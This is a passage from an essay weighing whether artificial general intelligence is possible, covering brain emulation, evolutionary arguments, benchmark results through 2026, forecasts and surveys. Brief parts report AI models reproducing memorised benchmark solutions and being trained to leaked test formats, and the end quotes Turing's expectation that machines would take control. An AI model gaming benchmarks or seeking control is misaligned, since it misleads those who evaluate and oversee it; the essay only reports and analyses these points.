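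Majumdar concludes that forecasts of AGI are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and the scoring. This is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but a forecaster can easily meet it by naming a set of tasks, a sample of people to compare the machine with, and a time limit. Majumdar objects that "human-level" is not a precise standard because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools. Choosing a sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues propose, mostly answers this objection. The choice is partly arbitrary, but the resulting standard is clear enough to judge whether a machine meets it.

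### What human breadth requires

Human-level breadth requires much less than solving every possible problem, or even knowing everything that humans collectively know. A writer for The Hinternet, an online publication, argued that AGI is impossible, assuming that it must be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. The writer later granted that defenders of AGI would do better to define it by the ability to learn such tasks. Under that definition, an AGI need not already know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, any more than an educated adult must.

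The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out artificial general intelligence. The theorem applies to every learner, so if it did, it would rule out human intelligence too. The tasks that people do have much in common. Objects persist when nobody is looking at them, causes come before effects, and the same words and numbers turn up in medicine, cookery and law. A learner with a bias towards these regularities can do well at a huge range of human tasks, and it doesn't matter if it does badly on tasks without patterns.

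An unsuitable bias can still make learning too slow to be useful. Guerzhoy grants that researchers may never find biases good enough for training AGI, but says he knows of no proof that finding them is mathematically impossible.

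## The brain as evidence that general intelligence can be built

Refuting an argument that AGI is impossible does not show that AGI is possible. The usual argument that it is possible starts from the human brain, a physical object that grows from ordinary matter and already learns the range of tasks an AGI would have to learn. Supporters argue that a computer could simulate a brain's physics, that engineers could copy a brain's wiring, or that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did.

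### Simulating the physics of a brain

The most abstract version of the argument depends on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. This is broader than the Church-Turing thesis, which covers only what a person can work out by following rules. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

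Landgrebe and Smith set out the first three steps of the argument in order to reject it. The last two connect it to AGI.

1. A human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes to any precision.
4. A simulation that gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs can do the cognitive tasks that the brain can do.
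5. So some program is generally intelligent.

Quantum mechanics gives step 2 an exact form. To find the state of a closed system after a time t, one applies the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

to its starting state. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and the forces within it, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. A brain is not a closed system, because blood, light and sound keep reaching it. But one could include the body and the room in the simulation, and the system would be larger but still finite.

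Ordinary computers can approximate quantum systems too, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. Writing down a general state of 300 particles, each with two possible conditions, takes 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90. A brain has roughly 10^26 particles. Most neuroscientists believe thought depends on much larger-scale events, such as nerve impulses. If they are wrong, step 5 might be true only of quantum computers.

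Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that physics has only incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that nobody has proved the principle, so the argument is not a proof. One can consistently reject step 3, as Penrose does when he holds that the brain uses physics no computer can reproduce. But the gaps in the models are gaps in physicists' knowledge, and nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer could not approximate, so the objection gives no particular reason to think that the principle fails for brains.

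Their objection that the equations and starting conditions can't be obtained applies here to the Hamiltonian and the state of all those particles. The objection is surely correct in this case, so nobody will build AGI this way. It does not affect step 5, which claims only that a suitable program exists.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. That is a good objection to forecasting the world by simulating a brain, but neither human intelligence nor AGI requires such forecasts. A simulated brain with cameras and a robot body could react to events as they happened, if it ran fast enough.

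The argument therefore supports the claim that a program with human abilities exists. If Deutsch's principle is true, no theorem can rule out such a program, although it might be far too large to run and impossible to find.

### Copying a brain's wiring

Whole brain emulation is a proposal for finding such a program without measuring every particle. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it in 2008, and Chalmers defended a philosophical argument from it in 2010. In outline, the argument is this:

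1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it works by ordinary physical causes.
2. Its abilities depend on how its parts affect one another, down to some level of detail but no further.
3. Engineers will be able to measure a brain at that level and run a copy on a computer.
4. The copy would have the abilities of the original.
5. So engineers will be able to build an AGI.

To explain what counts as a copy of a brain, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because its answers would have the same internal causes as the writer's.

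To make a copy, researchers slice a dead brain into extremely thin sections, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one section to the next. People then correct the software's errors. The resulting map of neurons and synapses, the junctions between them, is called a connectome. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the largest connectome so far by number of neurons, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The table combines their figures with those of Zanichelli and colleagues.

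| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped, synapse by synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 to 100 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, mostly uncorrected |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

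A human brain has about 518,000 times as many neurons as the fly. The largest corrected map grew from 25,000 neurons in 2020 to 166,000 in 2026, and at that rate a map would reach human size in about 2068. If we measure the rate from the first worm connectome in 1986 instead, the date is about 2109. Changing the starting point moves the date by about 40 years, which is a good reason not to trust either date.

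The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although compression has reduced some datasets by a factor of up to 128.

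Computing power is less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, using 11.2 million processor cores. But its connections came from MRI scans, which cannot show individual synapses, and the program regenerates synapses by a rule as it runs instead of storing measured ones. The simulated network is therefore the size of a human brain without being a copy of any person's wiring.

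### What a copied fly can do

Researchers can test step 2 in flies, because they have the full wiring and know what many of the cells are for. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a female fly's connectome of 172,433 cells without training it. Each simulated cell added up its inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. Two fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body. One rule set the firing of sensory cells in response to odours and approaching objects, and the other moved the legs according to the firing of leg motor cells.

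Twenty such flies walked through nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls, and reached an average of 95% of the sources. The flies reached 18% after the researchers shuffled the connections, keeping the number each cell had and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. They reached 2% when the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the original leg commands. So both the specific wiring and the feedback from the senses mattered.

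The study also showed what a wiring diagram lacks. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour, and only seven met the criteria they had set in advance. A signal for an emergency take-off did not reach the relevant motor neuron until they added an electrical junction by hand, because the connectome records only chemical synapses. An odour activated 68% of the cells in one layer of the fly's centre for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. To correct this, they had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength.

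A copied brain can also seem more accurate than it is. In March 2026, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* described a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean off dust, and eats. The company took the walking from controllers trained to imitate real flies, and set by hand how strongly particular brain cells influence the body. It acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team used a worm's connectome to make a virtual fly body walk, by training another network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains, realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Minnick and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because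 they trained nothing and compared the real wiring with shuffled wiring.

The difficulty in emulating a human brain is measuring the properties that a wiring map doesn't show. Nobody has recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers record activity in living brains and map wiring in dead ones, rarely from the same individual. Nobody knows how much chemical detail an emulation needs, or whether it has to include the brain's many cells that are not neurons. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that the necessary data are unobtainable is strongest here, but the limit they present as permanent might only reflect a lack of suitable instruments.

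*NeuroAI and Beyond (2026)*, a research roadmap, lists a working model of the whole human brain as a twenty-year goal. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, it will almost certainly not be a brain emulation.

### What evolution did without a designer

Engineers may not need to copy a brain if they can find their own way to produce one. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, state the evolutionary argument roughly as follows:

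1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before long.

Step 3 has some appeal because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They can also run a machine on mains electricity, whereas evolution first had to develop the chemistry by which cells get energy. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, confidence in engineers needs separate evidence, which the history of life does not provide. Moravec's comparison also shows that step 4 is little help in predicting dates, since people had watched birds for all of human history before anyone built an aeroplane.

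Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is step 2. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Observing that it evolved on Earth therefore does not tell us which case is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

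### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in such a room after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. The Self-Indication Assumption first makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people.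 The evidence from your room number cancels this out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be vastly more observers like us. It could outweigh evidence of a trillion trillion to one against that view. But the same reasoning implies that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that they live in one, which is a serious drawback to using the assumption to support a premise about AI. If we rely on the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we need evidence that a selection effect would not have guaranteed we would see.

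### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is evidence of this kind. Our existence required intelligence to evolve in our own line of ancestors, but not in any other. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

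Getting from a primitive nervous system to the intelligence of a crow is therefore probably not a matter of extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom identify several places where luck could still be hidden:

- Nervous systems themselves may have been extremely unlikely, since on their account these evolved only once.
- The wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure feature that later made intelligence possible in all its descendants.
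- A crow's kind of intelligence may not extend to human intelligence, just as a chess program does not extend to other tasks.
- No other lineage has reached the human level. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

Timing provides a further clue. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. So among planets where intelligence does evolve within a habitable period T, the share where it has evolved by time t is about

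(t/T)^n

On Earth, intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through the habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8^7) of the planets where it evolved would have got there this early. If it took 50, only about 1 in 70,000 would have. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one of them came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

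This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would still fit the timing. The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that we have no prior reason to expect the time it typically takes to develop to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier, so it is probably much longer.

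It matters to engineers which stage of evolution required luck. If the improbable event was the origin of life or of the first neurons, they may be able to avoid the problem, since they already have computers and simplified artificial neurons. The evidence from octopuses and crows covers part of the later history, which is likely to be more relevant to designing a mind. This evidence makes step 2 more plausible for that period, but doesn't establish it for the final step from crow-level to human intelligence.

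### Running evolution again

Someone might try to avoid step 3 by having a computer repeat evolution, with random variation and selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing this would need. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25, mostly in insects, and the relevant period at a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer would have to perform

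10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations per second.

Their full range is 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how much detail the model includes. The supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used peaks at about 2.7 × 10^18, so even the lowest figure would require nearly four trillion such machines.

Evolution is wasteful, so engineers simulating it could save a great deal of computation. It selects for resistance to parasites as well as for intelligence, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings might be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and that they have no good way to tell. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. If intelligence also needed extraordinary luck to evolve, the computer would have to repeat the process for an enormous number of planets. They doubt that simulating evolution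 will work, so the evolutionary argument still depends on the ingenuity of engineers.

### Possibility without a date or a method

Brains show that matter can be arranged into a general intelligence. One example is enough to show this, however rare it is, so no selection effect weakens the conclusion. But brains are made of living cells, so extending the conclusion to digital computers also requires Deutsch's principle, or at least the weaker claim that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for thought. The weaker claim is very plausible, so it is also very plausible that AGI is possible in principle. That possibility is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028, in 2500 or never.

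The arguments also do not guarantee that training a digital network on data will be enough. An emulation would get its abilities from measurements of an existing brain. A child learns from experience, but starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody knows how much of that preparation training can replace.

Deutsch himself is confident that AGI is possible but doubts current methods. According to Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, he thinks it requires a breakthrough in philosophy first. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and then try to refute them, rather than extracting theories from observations. Nobody can yet say how people come up with explanations or criticise them, and Deutsch thinks a programmer would have to know this to create AGI. In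 a 2012 essay he wrote that hoping to create AGI without understanding it is "like expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough".

The comparison is a convincing argument against the view that size alone must produce intelligence, but a less convincing one for the claim that understanding has to come first. Someone who copied a brain accurately enough would have an AGI without knowing how people form explanations, and evolution produced human intelligence before anyone existed to understand it. Deutsch could reply that evolution's variation and selection resemble Popper's guessing and refuting more closely than training a network to fit data does. That would be an objection to a particular method, and it would fail if a network trained that way learned to guess and refute for itself.

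## What machines can already do, and what it proves

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, published ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions. A player has to guess how each game works, test the guess and drop it if it fails. This is close to the guessing and refuting that Deutsch says nobody knows how to program. The best AI models scored under 1% at first, but in November one of them scored 100%.

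Results like this are the basis of an argument from performance:

1. Critics have repeatedly named abilities that machines would not acquire, or not for a very long time.
2. Machines have since acquired most of them.
3. The abilities machines still lack are not different in kind from the ones they have acquired.
4. So machines will probably acquire the rest.

This argument is an induction that mirrors the one from clumsy machines that Turing complained about in 1950. Step 3 is the most doubtful. People build benchmarks for abilities they can score, so a long record of beaten benchmarks is only weak evidence about abilities nobody knows how to score.

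Step 2 is easier to check, because critics wrote down which abilities they thought machines lacked. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled around 2019, lists building causal models of the world, learning abstract rules, carrying lessons from one task to another, and using common sense in new situations. It also includes older complaints that robot arms could not handle objects well and that computers could not answer open-ended questions. Robots remain behind, but the games test causal models and abstract rules fairly directly.

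### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers, so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents. They also required that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps fail to complete any level after the easy first one.

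The foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The scores below also draw on ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

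| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup for GPT-6 Astra also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had attributed the company's low results to the lack of these two features. Changes to the surrounding software can raise scores even more. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the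 public games from 13% to 95%, although the researchers reran the games it did badly on and kept the better score.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the higher figure. The criticism is fair if the aim is to compare companies' models, which is what the standard setup is for, but it matters less to whether AGI is possible. A person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and anyone who builds an AGI can put whatever software they like around the model.

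In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that any machine that solved the games would need far more exploration than people. The model kept track of the games in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a change to a coloured mechanism. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he felt vindicated. He also said that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

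### A mathematics test and a famous theorem

FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its fourth tier contains the hardest problems. When Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score up to 98%.

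The people who write a benchmark already know the answers, but AI has also helped solve a problem that nobody knew how to solve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also ran checks, which confirmed the original and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

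Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so this shows that a machine can contribute ideas that experts lacked. Because Alpöge guided the early work, the result doesn't show what Claude would have done without an expert to steer it.

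Proving famous theorems is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Hardly anyone can do it, and a machine that could do it might still be unable to run a school office.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that benchmark scores are good evidence of general ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, with solutions graded by automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions.

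The 59.4% applies only to problems the model had trouble with, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Tests that reject correct answers also make a model look worse than it is. But OpenAI also found evidence that scores were inflated, since models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public, came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of this gap exists because Pro's tasks are longer and harder.

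A model can also benefit from practising for a test without having seen the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent puzzles like those in a test, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms, millions of times over. The model would then hardly need to adapt to the real test, even though that test had stayed secret. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, the model Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

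This makes the rise on ARC-AGI-2, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, less impressive than it looks. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for, because its designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, though companies may still have trained on many games they made themselves. The Riemann proof is the best answer to the objection, since there was no existing proof to leak. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a faulty benchmark does not show that the ability is missing.

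### Answers that a computer can check

Machines may have advanced so quickly in mathematics, programming and games because a computer can check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a computer can tell exactly whether an answer is right. The second condition comes from how companies train the models. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to answers that passed the check. This works for mathematical proofs, which can be checked with Lean, but no program can check whether a eulogy is good or whether a bakery should open a second shop.

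Marcus likewise expects GPT-6 Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that its games are limited in this way, since their rules never change and each has a definite end. Faisal says ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is supposed to test whether machines can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

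Some of the evidence on the other side comes from tasks closer to an ordinary job, though these tasks are also scored. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better reply is that checkable problems can contain a lot of open-ended work. Lean can confirm that a proof step is valid, but not that it is useful. Someone has to judge which valid steps are worth pursuing, and near the end of the Riemann proof Claude was apparently better at this than Alpöge. Players of ARC-AGI-3 must also work out the goal for themselves. This partly answers the objection that language models cannot form goals in new situations, though discovering a designer's goal is easier than deciding what is worth doing.

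This doubt will be hard to settle with benchmarks, because they usually include only tasks that have a definite score. People also learn tasks slowly when feedback is late or ambiguous, so a machine does not have to be brilliant at such tasks to match them.

### Learning from a few examples

Another complaint on AI Impacts' list was that machines need far more data than people. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It had first imitated human games and then, by one estimate, played against itself for 60,000 years. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

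Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an interview about the ARC tests, says human learning is "orders of magnitude" ahead of AI because people can pick up a new rule from one or two examples. But the best models now score almost 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the average person, who scored 66%. Small models can also make progress on these puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, compared with 3% for o3.

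GPT-6 Astra's efficient use of actions in ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence that the gap has closed for some kinds of learning. But the action count excludes the model's enormous training and its reasoning between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game, and estimated that the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

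Whether the training should count depends on what we want to know. An employer cares how quickly a new assistant learns the firm's procedures, not how many books it read beforehand. If one long period of training lets a model learn many new tasks quickly, the training is a bit like the evolution that prepared human brains. A stronger doubt concerns skills that take people years to learn. The designers made each game solvable in about 20 minutes, so success at the games is little evidence that a model could learn a trade with as much practice as an apprentice gets.

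### Learning that lasts

People also keep what they learn, so someone who starts a new job is usually better at it after six months. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025. The ARC-AGI-3 results do not show that this problem is gone, because in both setups GPT-6 Astra's weights stayed the same and it learned a game only through its notes and the reasoning it kept.

Agents can nevertheless achieve a lot by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries short sequences of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The agent scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. No one had trained it on the test games. Another prize-winning method in the same competition lets a model write code to search a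 complete record of what it has seen and done.

Files work well for facts and rules that can be put into words. They may work less well for know-how of the kind Dreyfus described, such as a mechanic's feel for an engine. To learn such know-how, a system might have to adjust its weights as it works. Researchers can already do this for a single puzzle. In 2024, teams that briefly trained their models during the test reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Doing so for months and across many tasks is much harder, because neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

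This is the clearest remaining gap between present systems and AGI. It might close without any change to the weights if models get good enough at keeping and using notes, but none of these tests lasted long enough to show whether it would.

### A forecast of less than one in a thousand

A sceptic combined these doubts in a detailed case on an online forum in October and November 2025. They put the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly below 0.1%, and were at least 95% confident of this.

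The sceptic argued that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, that language models lack this ability, and that making them bigger would not help. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up one form of their training by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The data do not exist for many jobs. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy, for instance, because sessions are private. Jobs also keep changing, so a fixed set of skills goes out of date. The sceptic also said that language models had not produced a single correct new idea in any scientific or academic field.

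Some of this still stands, including the points about psychotherapy and changing jobs. But the claim about new ideas was out of date within a year, after an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptic also suggested two tests that models were sure to fail, ARC-AGI-2 and a video game they had never seen, but models now do very well on both. An earlier post on the same forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, had treated slow progress on such problems as strong evidence against AGI in the very near future. Anyone who accepted that reasoning should now consider AGI more likely than they did then. Ord's figure may be right for the kind of scaling it describes, but the scores rose without requiring five times the world's electricity.

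The forecast was too confident even when the sceptic made it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the case is mistaken, and that if it is, the probability of AGI by 2032 is 10%. The mistaken case alone then contributes

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%,

which is five times the sceptic's limit. To keep the total below 0.1%, the probability of AGI would have to be under 2% even if the whole case were wrong. Few people could justify that much confidence about a field that changes so quickly.

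The sceptic had said that if AGI needs a new approach, that approach is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working system within seven years. A researcher who also thinks that language models will not lead to AGI replied on the forum, distinguishing a strong version of this claim, that the probability is below 10%, from a weak one, that it is below 90%. The researcher thought that the sceptic had asserted the strong version but defended only the weak one, and suggested starting from about 50%, since language models had gone from obscurity in 2018 to passing difficult written exams in 2025.

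The sceptic answered that the estimate was an intuition, and pointed to examples of slower progress. Neural networks made their breakthrough in recognising images 41 years after their main training method was invented in 1970. LeCun had said that his own plan for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more.

The researcher is right that an intuition cannot support a probability as extreme as 0.1%, but the case for 50% is also weak. Language models are one obscure idea that succeeded, and most obscure ideas in AI fail. The rise of language models also took seven years and, in the researcher's own view, did not produce AGI. A probability between the two figures is more reasonable, and it matters only if present methods fall short of AGI.

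### What AI researchers expect

In surveys, researchers mostly give later dates for AGI than enthusiasts do, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence". According to AI Impacts, they defined this as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than the usual sense of AGI because machines must be cheaper as well as better. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

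In the same 2023 survey, a separate question about occupations produced the much later date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents were guessing and that neither date deserves much weight.

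In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The sceptic on the forum cited a figure like this as a judgment on language models, but the survey's phrase doesn't mention them. A respondent could also doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect a new approach to succeed soon.

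These researchers all answered before the results of 2026. The forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, so their expectations may have changed since then.

### Who says AGI has arrived

Some people think the forecasts are irrelevant because AGI already exists. The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that o3 was AGI, even though it could solve hardly any ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Huang and Chen and colleagues think later systems are AGI. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun, based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% result.

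ARC Prize, which designed the test, does not accept that conclusion. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and after GPT-6 Astra's result it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Marcus also denied that the result was proof, though he called it impressive.

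The score does not show that GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's definition either. The Charter's standard is economically valuable work, which puzzle games don't test. OpenAI has a benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

If AGI has to match the range of human abilities and keep learning, nobody has yet shown that it exists. A system that spent six months in an office job, dealt with whatever came up, and got better at the work would be stronger evidence than another perfect test score.

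## How the exercise of supposing AGI is near works

Nobody has yet shown that AGI exists, but people can suppose that it will exist by a certain date and examine what else they would then have to believe. This exercise has no known founding text, and people seem to have come up with versions of it separately, for different purposes.

### From a radio talk to AI strategy

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) assumed "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility and looked at the consequences of building them. He expected intellectuals to oppose the project for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. The machines, he said, would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.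 He thought they would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

Turing set no date. In another broadcast that year, he said only that if machines ever surpassed us, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. The consequences he described also all come after people start building the machines, so they could not help a listener in 1951 judge whether such machines were coming.

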